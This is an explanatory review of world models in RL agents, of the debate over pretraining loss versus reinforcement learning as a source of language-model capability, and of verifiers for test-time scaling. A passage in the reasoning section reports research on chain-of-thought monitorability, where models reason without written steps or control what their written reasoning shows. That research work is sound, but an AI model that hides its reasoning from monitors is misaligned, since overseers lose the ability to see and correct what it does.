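Value equivalence concerns an agent with a fixed task, while the theorems concern agents that can pursue many tasks. A robot rewarded only for reaching its charger doesn't need to model the vase. If users can also ask it to keep the vase intact, or to reach the charger by the route least likely to break anything, it needs to predict how often the fast route breaks the vase.

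Grimm and colleagues show how added requirements narrow the set of acceptable models. With ten states and two actions, a full transition table has 200 entries. If a model must give correct Bellman updates for a set of functions under both actions, each independent function added to the set lowers the upper limit on the model's remaining freedom by 20 dimensions. With ten functions, the limit is zero and only the true table is left. A goal that depends on a new feature of the world acts like an extra function, because the model has to get that feature right to evaluate the goal.

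MuZero, trained on a single game, doesn't meet the premises of Richens and colleagues' theorem, so it can excel at that game with a very incomplete model. Nayebi likewise points out that no theorem can prove an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. How much an agent must be able to predict therefore depends partly on the range of standards it must use to evaluate outcomes.

### Dreamer-type agents

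The Dreamer agents learn to predict more of what they observe than MuZero does. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which has separate networks for the world model, the critic (a value function) and the actor (a policy). The world model encodes each observation in a compact form and predicts the next code from the agent's action. It predicts rewards, but it must also reconstruct the original observation from its code. If a vase is visible on the screen, leaving it out of the code increases the reconstruction error, even if no reward depends on the vase.

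DreamerV3's actor and critic learn from imagined 16-step sequences that the world model generates. In the real environment, DreamerV3 follows the actor without searching. It therefore uses the world model's forecasts only during training, which is also when MuZero gained most of its benefit from search. DreamerV3 still needs the world model after training, because the actor takes the model's encoded state as input.

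DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. In an ablation, its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on the training signals from reward and value.

An earlier version gave a more mixed result. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that when reward predictions no longer influenced the model's internal representation, performance improved on 15 games, fell on 22 and stayed level on 18. Predicting rewards can help the representation capture small but important details, but can also make it too specific to rewards the agent has already seen.

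Dreamer 4 separates prediction from evaluation more fully. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict Minecraft video. It needed recorded actions for only a small part of the footage.
2. The researchers added components that predict actions and rewards for a given task.
3. The policy improved through reinforcement learning on imagined play, with a newly added value function, while the main network stayed fixed.

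The network's design also keeps information about the current task out of the model's predictions of the world, so the task can affect those predictions only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the model might learn that an agent whose task is to find diamonds tends to find them, and predict diamonds whatever the agent does.

Dreamer 4 collected diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practicing in the real game. It substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that had also learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. It still needed a reward function and a policy, but the researchers could add both after the world model had learned how the game works.

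Designs of this type remain in use. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reports experiments with DreamerV3 and two relatives that have different kinds of memory. All three keep the division into world model, critic and actor. In all three, errors build up over imagined sequences, and a policy trained on those sequences can learn to exploit the errors, a weakness that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes.

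### Testing what a model predicts about actions

Researchers often judge a learned model by how well it predicts reward and value. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026) tested whether this is enough, using five sizes of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model of hidden states, on a simulated cheetah running task. Vakalis rolled each model forward five steps with recorded actions and compared the predicted hidden state with the encoding of what happened.

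| Parameters | Score on the task | Five-step error | Reward error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.66 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.80 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.70 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.78 |

The five-step error ranked the models almost exactly by score. The usual measures, reward error and value error, did not, and the best agent had the second-highest of each. Both were still highest for the largest model, whose score had collapsed. When Vakalis rescaled the two errors by how much reward and value normally vary, they also ranked the models by score. The evidence comes from five related models on one task, and the largest model performed well on four other tasks.

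A second study, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), examined the narrower question of whether a model predicts what difference an action makes. From the same starting point, Vakalis tried different actions in the simulator and in the model and compared their effects on the cheetah's speed five steps later. Vakalis mainly tested three copies of LeWorldModel, which learns from video without any reward.

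The cheetah's current speed could be read from each copy's hidden state, but the models' predictions of how the actions would change that speed were worse than a guess that the actions would have no effect. The overall change in the hidden state was roughly right, but the part that represented speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and had almost no relation to the real effect.

This severe failure appeared in none of five copies of another model, PreJEPA, and in only one of three copies of LeWorldModel on a task that involves spinning an object with a finger. But in all three tests, every copy predicted the effects of actions less accurately than the same readout recovered them from the real outcomes.

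Training without reward had seemed to help by a broader measure. Vakalis found that LeWorldModel's error in forecasting the cheetah's observations as a whole was less than half that of TD-MPC2. Vakalis did not test whether the errors about speed would ruin a plan. But a planner chooses between actions by comparing their predicted effects, so a model with good forecasts overall could still lead it to choose the wrong action.

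## Language models: what text prediction supplies and what reinforcement learning adds

MuZero's model and search are separate parts, so Hamrick and colleagues could replace the model with a true simulator or remove the search. A language model doesn't have separate parts like these, so the closest equivalent to an ablation is comparing its two stages of training, pretraining and reinforcement learning. If models became more capable whenever their text prediction improved, and only then, prediction would look like the main source of their competence.

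In late 2026 the chief scientists of two leading companies disagreed publicly about this. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argued that most AI methods merely harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and suggested that companies slow AI development by agreeing not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with his own company's record. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

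### How to measure prediction

Pretraining loss is usually a *log-perplexity*. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose two models read the same three tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
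| Probability from model X | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | |
| Minus its logarithm | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Probability from model Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Minus its logarithm | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

Model Y predicts better, so its loss is lower. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, or 2.15 for model X and 1.71 for model Y. Model X is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

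Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent. An ideal code uses 2 bits for a token with a probability of 1/4 and 1 bit for a token with a probability of 1/2, so better predictions produce a shorter file.

OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. GPT-4o had a log-perplexity of 0.904 and the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 40% to about 47%. This measures only prediction, so a model gets as much credit for predicting a programmer's bug as for predicting the fix.

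### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan compared loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic calculates its own version. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report these figures from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
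| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies used different data and units, so their losses can't be compared. But within each company, the index rose a lot while prediction stayed about the same. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer, and o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o. Better prediction also helped, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o without that training in reasoning.

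A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

The 22 points measure what more reinforcement learning added to a model that could already predict text well, not reinforcement learning's share of o3's competence. All the models in the table began with an enormous amount of pretraining. The table also lacks a model with GPT-4.5's loss and o3's reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the two gains would add up or whether a better base model would have made the training work better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came close to GPT-4.5's loss. But OpenAI had more than a year of other improvements to put into GPT-5.5.

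### The fall in loss since early 2026

Kaplan's examples come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved. GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The timing fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports that the best index score began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

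Then pretraining started to improve quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, getting from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years.

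Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, and its models became much more capable, as the figures in 机器之心 show:

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
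| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Large improvements in prediction went with large gains in ability over the whole period, as Pachocki's view implies, but the relation is looser from one model to the next. The index rose 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while loss fell by only 0.002. It rose another 4.8 points at the next step, while loss fell by 0.011. The August internal model predicts about as well as Fable 5.2 but scores 3.6 points lower.

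Improvement in OpenAI's index scores sped up less than improvement in its loss, according to METR's analysis, which 机器之心 also covers. METR puts the speed-up in loss at about 4 to 10 times, a wide range. Both companies were also improving reinforcement learning at the same time, so a table like this one would look much the same if reinforcement learning had produced most of the improvement.

### Doubts about the loss figures

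Log-perplexity depends on how a company cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.25. If the word is one token, its loss is 1.39. If it is two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the average loss per token is 0.69, even though the model gives the whole word the same probability. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its per-token loss look better. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for this.

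The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. OpenAI also tested only on code, and newer models train on more code, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on other text. The kind of text used for testing seems not to matter much for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, calculated loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous set, and the three losses rose and fell together.

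A capable model can also score badly on text prediction. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur, but it could still be extremely capable. Ordinary design choices can have a milder effect. For example, changing how the learning rate shrinks at the end of pretraining can make the loss worse without weakening the finished model.

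Another critic, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the figures but thinks the bend in OpenAI's curve mostly shows a company catching up. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, we can infer little from the fast rate about how quickly prediction will improve from now on.

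The index scores also have a rival explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI agents that help with research. The blogger nostalgebraist asks in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* whether both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic getting it later. If so, much of Anthropic's recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which supports Kaplan's side of the argument, even though its models' loss was falling too.

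### Ability at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to separate the two influences statistically, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis predicts a model's index score from its base model's loss and its release date:

score = a + b × loss + c × date

The estimated yearly gain among models whose base models predict equally well, c, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as progress overall. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

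The date stands for everything except loss that changed over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning, and training on solutions written by stronger models, so the result doesn't establish an even split between prediction and evaluation. The formula also adds the two effects, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning works better on a better base model. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

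Nobody seems to know how strong that interaction is. Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better base models, and they find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. By contrast, Pachocki says in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim that progress in compression is the main way surprising new capabilities emerge. He expects more of them when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November.

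### Reasoning without written steps

Index scores combine different abilities, and how much each stage of training contributes may vary from one ability to another. A language model can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. These steps serve as working memory because the model can read them as it continues.

Researchers at OpenAI read models' written reasoning to monitor what the models are doing, so a team there separately studied how well models reason without written steps and how well they control what those steps contain. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity, and that some changes in architecture also help. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated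 data could instead make a model better at controlling its written reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the perplexity of a base model is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Architecture makes the newest cases hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that runs information through the same layers several times, so it may do more unwritten reasoning for reasons other than better prediction.

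The division between pretraining and reinforcement learning resembles the one in chess, where a better network plays better moves instantly and search improves on them given time. Pretraining seems to help most with immediate answers. In the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, most of the gain went to models that had learned to use time and written steps well. Reinforcement learning will therefore look more important on a benchmark that allows long reasoning than on one that demands an immediate answer.

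### Does reinforcement learning create ability or select it?

Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. On this view, reinforcement learning only makes a model produce things it could already produce more often. The exponential formula for the best trained policy is consistent with this, since it multiplies the base model's probabilities and so cannot raise a probability of zero.

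Researchers test the idea with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@10 of 18% and a pass@100 of 87%. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

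| Attempts | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. The trained models' solutions were also ones that the base models were already reasonably likely to produce. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

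A high pass@k can overstate what a base model can do. Answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing gives a pass@1,000 of 63%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on competition problems even with many attempts.

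Training for longer may also change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k with many attempts did not improve or fell. The starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so the experiment does not compare reinforcement learning with pretraining alone.

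The researchers periodically reset the penalty for moving away from the starting model by making the current model the new reference point. This could matter because the penalty limits how far training can shift the odds between answers. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, training can multiply one answer's odds against another by at most about 22,000. One reset squares that limit, to about 485 million. An answer can therefore go from practically impossible to common in a few rounds, even though each round only reweights what the model could already produce.

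Easier problems can help in the same way. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, and the base model takes each of them once in a thousand attempts. It finds the whole solution once in a million attempts, so there would almost never be a success to reward during training. Training on easier problems that need only the first step might raise the chance of that step to one half. The model would then find the full solution once in 2,000 attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

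For long tasks, it matters little in practice whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or selects one the model already has. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. Defenders of the selection view are right that the base model could already do the task, but one success in 70,000 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out.

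Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence that short runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do. We can infer little from it about the much larger runs behind current models, which cover many more kinds of task and in which one round of training builds on another.

### Why a gain from reinforcement learning is not a gain from evaluation

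Reinforcement learning adds a reward function, but a training run also supplies new problems, many attempts at them, and the computation to learn from those attempts. Its gains therefore can't all be credited to evaluation. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of training environments. Each new one provides tasks that may not have appeared in the model's training text, along with a way to score them.

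Some of what a model learns during reinforcement learning is prediction. An agent that edits code learns which commands fail and what error messages usually mean. These are facts about the world, and the agent would still need them if its reward changed. Kaplan also suggests that a limit on pretraining might lead companies to move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Anyone comparing the stages would then credit reinforcement learning with gains that came from ordinary text prediction.

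The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 also includes a difference in computation at the time of use, because o3 writes far more before it answers. Pretraining also involves evaluation, because developers judge which text is worth predicting and discard bad text before training begins.

A cleaner test keeps the problems, the attempts and the computation the same and changes only the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard mathematics test by about 29 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by about 21. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so they could not have taught the model any mathematics. Instead, they made it write out its reasoning as computer code more often, a method it already used with good results.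 Random rewards often did not improve models from other families.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Qwen model had seen the test during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they repeated the comparison on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems.

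## Language-model reasoning with verifiers

A language model can also do better without further training if it writes many answers to each question and a verifier chooses one. The model that writes the answers, called the *generator*, is usually separate from the verifier, so researchers can replace one and keep the other. This makes each one's contribution easier to measure than in pretraining and reinforcement learning.

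### Coverage and selection

The procedure can fail because no sample is correct, or because the system returns a wrong answer when a correct one was available. *Coverage* is the chance that at least one sample is correct, the same quantity as pass@k. *Selection* is the choice of which sample to return. Therefore

chance of success = coverage × chance of returning a correct answer when there is one

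*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how far coverage can exceed success. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small Llama 3 model's coverage reached 98% as it drew more samples, but returning the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. Most of the failures came from selection, since the model had generated a correct answer to nearly every problem.

Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, often grows more slowly with additional samples than a model's average accuracy suggests. This model solved the average problem on 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would give a coverage of 96%. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in samples from a second model, a Gemma model, raised the score by 1.6 points. The gain would have been 5 points if the two models'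 failures had been independent, but they tended to fail on the same problems.

### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose a generator answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time. A verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. Out of 1,000 samples, about 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. The verifier accepts, on average, 45 of the correct answers and 47.5 of the wrong ones, so the returned answer is correct only about 49% of the time.

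Drawing more samples adds correct and wrong answers to the accepted pile in the same proportion, so it can't raise the 49%. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of success with N samples:

(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here a is the probability that a sample is correct and the verifier accepts it (0.045), and s is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample, correct or not (0.0925).

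| Samples | Coverage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 49% |

With few samples, the main obstacle is coverage. By 100 samples, it is almost entirely selection. Some improvements raise the limit much more than others:

| Change | Limit on success |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| The verifier accepts every correct answer | 51% |
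| The verifier accepts only 1% of wrong answers | 83% |
| The generator is right 20% of the time | 82% |

Wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1, so the share of wrong answers that the verifier approves matters a great deal. It approves 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 18. That turns odds of 1 to 19 into 18 to 19, or about 49%. If the generator were right half the time, the same approval would give odds of 18 to 1, or about 95%. A verifier that is good enough for easy questions may therefore be inadequate for hard ones. A better generator also makes approved answers more likely to be correct, even if the verifier stays the same.

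Many systems return the answer with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. Iyengar shows that the limit of their accuracy is the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

A verifier can make results worse when the agent makes very few attempts. In one set of tests, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of software issues with a single attempt at each. Discarding every attempt that the verifier scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the system had no other attempt to submit.

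### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers range from exact checks to rough guesses. A proof checker directly applies the standard of correctness, while a trained verifier only predicts whether an answer meets it. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes most of the types in this table.

| Verifier | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
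| Proof checker | Confirms that each step follows from formal rules | Needs a formal proof |
| Test suite | Runs a program on chosen inputs | Misses errors that those inputs don't trigger |
| Outcome scorer | Gives one score to a whole solution | May approve faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Step-by-step scorer | Scores each step separately | Needs many labeled steps for training |
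| Reasoning verifier | Writes out an analysis before its verdict | Uses a lot of computation |
| Majority vote | Counts how many samples reach the same answer | Fails when a wrong answer is the most common |

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early outcome scorer, a verifier trained to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. The verifier learned from 100 solutions that GPT-3 models wrote to each of several thousand grade-school problems. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that their verifiers often relied on coarse clues instead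 of checking solutions thoroughly.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a step-by-step scorer on 800,000 human labels. It estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates. Four steps at 0.95 each give a solution a score of 0.81, but lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.17. Picking the highest-scoring solution to each problem solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems, more than using an outcome scorer or a majority vote. The two scorers had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which both were trained on the same solutions, and the step-by-step scorer again did better.

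Human labels for steps are expensive, so many developers now label steps automatically. According to V and colleagues, a common method labels a step correct if a model can continue from it to the right final answer within a fixed number of tries. This method can mark a valid step as incorrect when the model fails to reach the answer from it, or accept a mistake that the model later recovers from. Because the label depends on how well the model continues, a scorer trained this way is closer to a value function than to a check of each step.

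How much computation verification uses matters because the same computation could produce more samples. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested a small outcome scorer on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 32 samples per problem.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single sample, no selection | 51.9% |
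| Highest score | 60.8% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% |
| Highest total score for an answer | 68.8% |

The last method combines voting with scoring by adding up the scores each answer receives. An answer that appears four times with a score of 0.5 each time totals 2, so it beats an answer that appears once with a score of 0.95. Scoring the solutions took only 2% as much computation as writing them, while checking them with a reasoning verifier took over 50% more than writing them. For the same total computation, combining votes with the small scorer worked better than the reasoning verifier up to a fairly large budget. Beyond that, more samples added little and the reasoning verifier did better.

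### Combining weak verifiers

Several weak verifiers may work better together than any one of them does alone. Suppose one answer in four is correct, so the odds that an answer is correct are 1 to 3. Verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by 3. Verifier B accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies them by 2. If their errors are independent, approval from both multiplies the odds by 6. The odds become 2 to 1, which raises the chance that the answer is correct from 25% to 67%.

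*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) used this principle to combine 33 reward models and language-model judges. Its method, Weaver, gives more weight to more accurate verifiers. Weaver estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree with one another, and needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. A Llama model from 2024 wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

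| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

The methods that choose among 100 answers all used the same generator, so Weaver's advantage of 15.5 points over majority vote came entirely from better evaluation. Weaver brought the old Llama model up to about the level of o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 86.7% with one answer per question. A far smaller verifier, with 400 million parameters, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy after being trained on Weaver's scores.

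Combining verifiers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems. Replacing one call with the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges multiplied the acceptance rate for correct answers by 1.026 and the rate for wrong answers by 1.052. Extra calls raise the limit on success only if they increase the acceptance rate for correct answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones, so they gave almost no benefit here. On a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

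Weaver's advantage may not carry over either. When Iyengar used its released scores to choose among another Llama model's answers to those science questions, accuracy was about 43%, compared with 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

No fixed split of computation between generating and verifying worked best in every case. Always using the strongest model lowered the score by about 12 points on one mathematics set, because small compute budgets did not allow even one sample from it. Calling judges nine times per answer lowered the score on the science questions by 3.8 points once the calls counted against the budget. Iyengar's method first measures the generators' accuracy and the verifiers' errors on a small set of labeled problems, then uses the success formula to divide the budget. On new problems, it came within 0.8 points of the best division found in hindsight.

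### Is checking easier than producing?

Researchers use the term *generation-verification gap* in two nearly opposite senses. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it as coverage minus the success rate after selection, so a large gap means that verification is the weak part. By this measure, Weaver's gap is 4.2 points (91.9% − 87.7%) and majority vote's is 19.7. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses the term for a model's tendency to check answers more reliably than it produces them, so a large gap means that verification is the strong part.

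There is a good argument that checking a solution should often be easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a chain of deductions. The generator has to find a chain from the problem to the answer, while a verifier only has to check the links. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible chains, but the verifier checks only 20 steps.

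The advantage of a separate generator is that it saves computation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can serve as a generator if a program proposes candidates and tests each one. With unlimited computation, this search would be enough to produce an answer. Whether such a search can be avoided in general is the P versus NP question, which is still open. The argument assumes that a solution contains evidence for its own correctness. If a verifier is given only the number 42 as the answer to a hard problem, it may have to solve the problem itself to check it.

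*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the claim on difficult mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then judged each step of their own work, and human experts labeled the steps. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a verifier that approved every step would match the generator's score. If 80% of the steps were correct, it would be right 80% of the time. Scoring above that baseline shows that the models could recognize some of their errors, but not that checking was easy for them.

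Recognizing some errors does not guarantee that a model will select better answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested a method in which the model that generates the answers also verifies them. Although the method could choose from 100 answers, its accuracy on each of their four tests stayed within 0.6 points of the accuracy of taking the first answer.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied when verification fails, using 15 models, mostly from 2024, as both generators and verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers recognized correct answers more often on easy problems. They often solved the problem themselves for comparison, and their own solutions were wrong more often on harder problems. In the hard set, the verifier had made such a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

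Verifiers had more trouble detecting errors from stronger generators. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models' solutions often contained obvious errors, such as contradictions, while strong models tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. If each generator were right half the time and the verifier accepted every correct answer, keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy to 76% for the weak model but only 55% for the strong one.

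In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model led a 9-billion-parameter one by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after they added GPT-4o as a verifier, so the verifier partly substituted for a better generator. But with the strongest generators, neither GPT-4o nor a much smaller verifier helped much.

How often a test suite passes wrong programs also depends on the model that wrote them. Iyengar reports that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B passed the original tests of a popular programming benchmark, compared with 31% of wrong programs from GPT-4o. Developers therefore need to remeasure a verifier's errors whenever they change the generator.

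### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

For factual questions, the difference between checking an answer and producing one comes more from memory than from search. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognize a fact as true before they could produce it when asked. With further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the invented facts sooner than the ability to recognize them.

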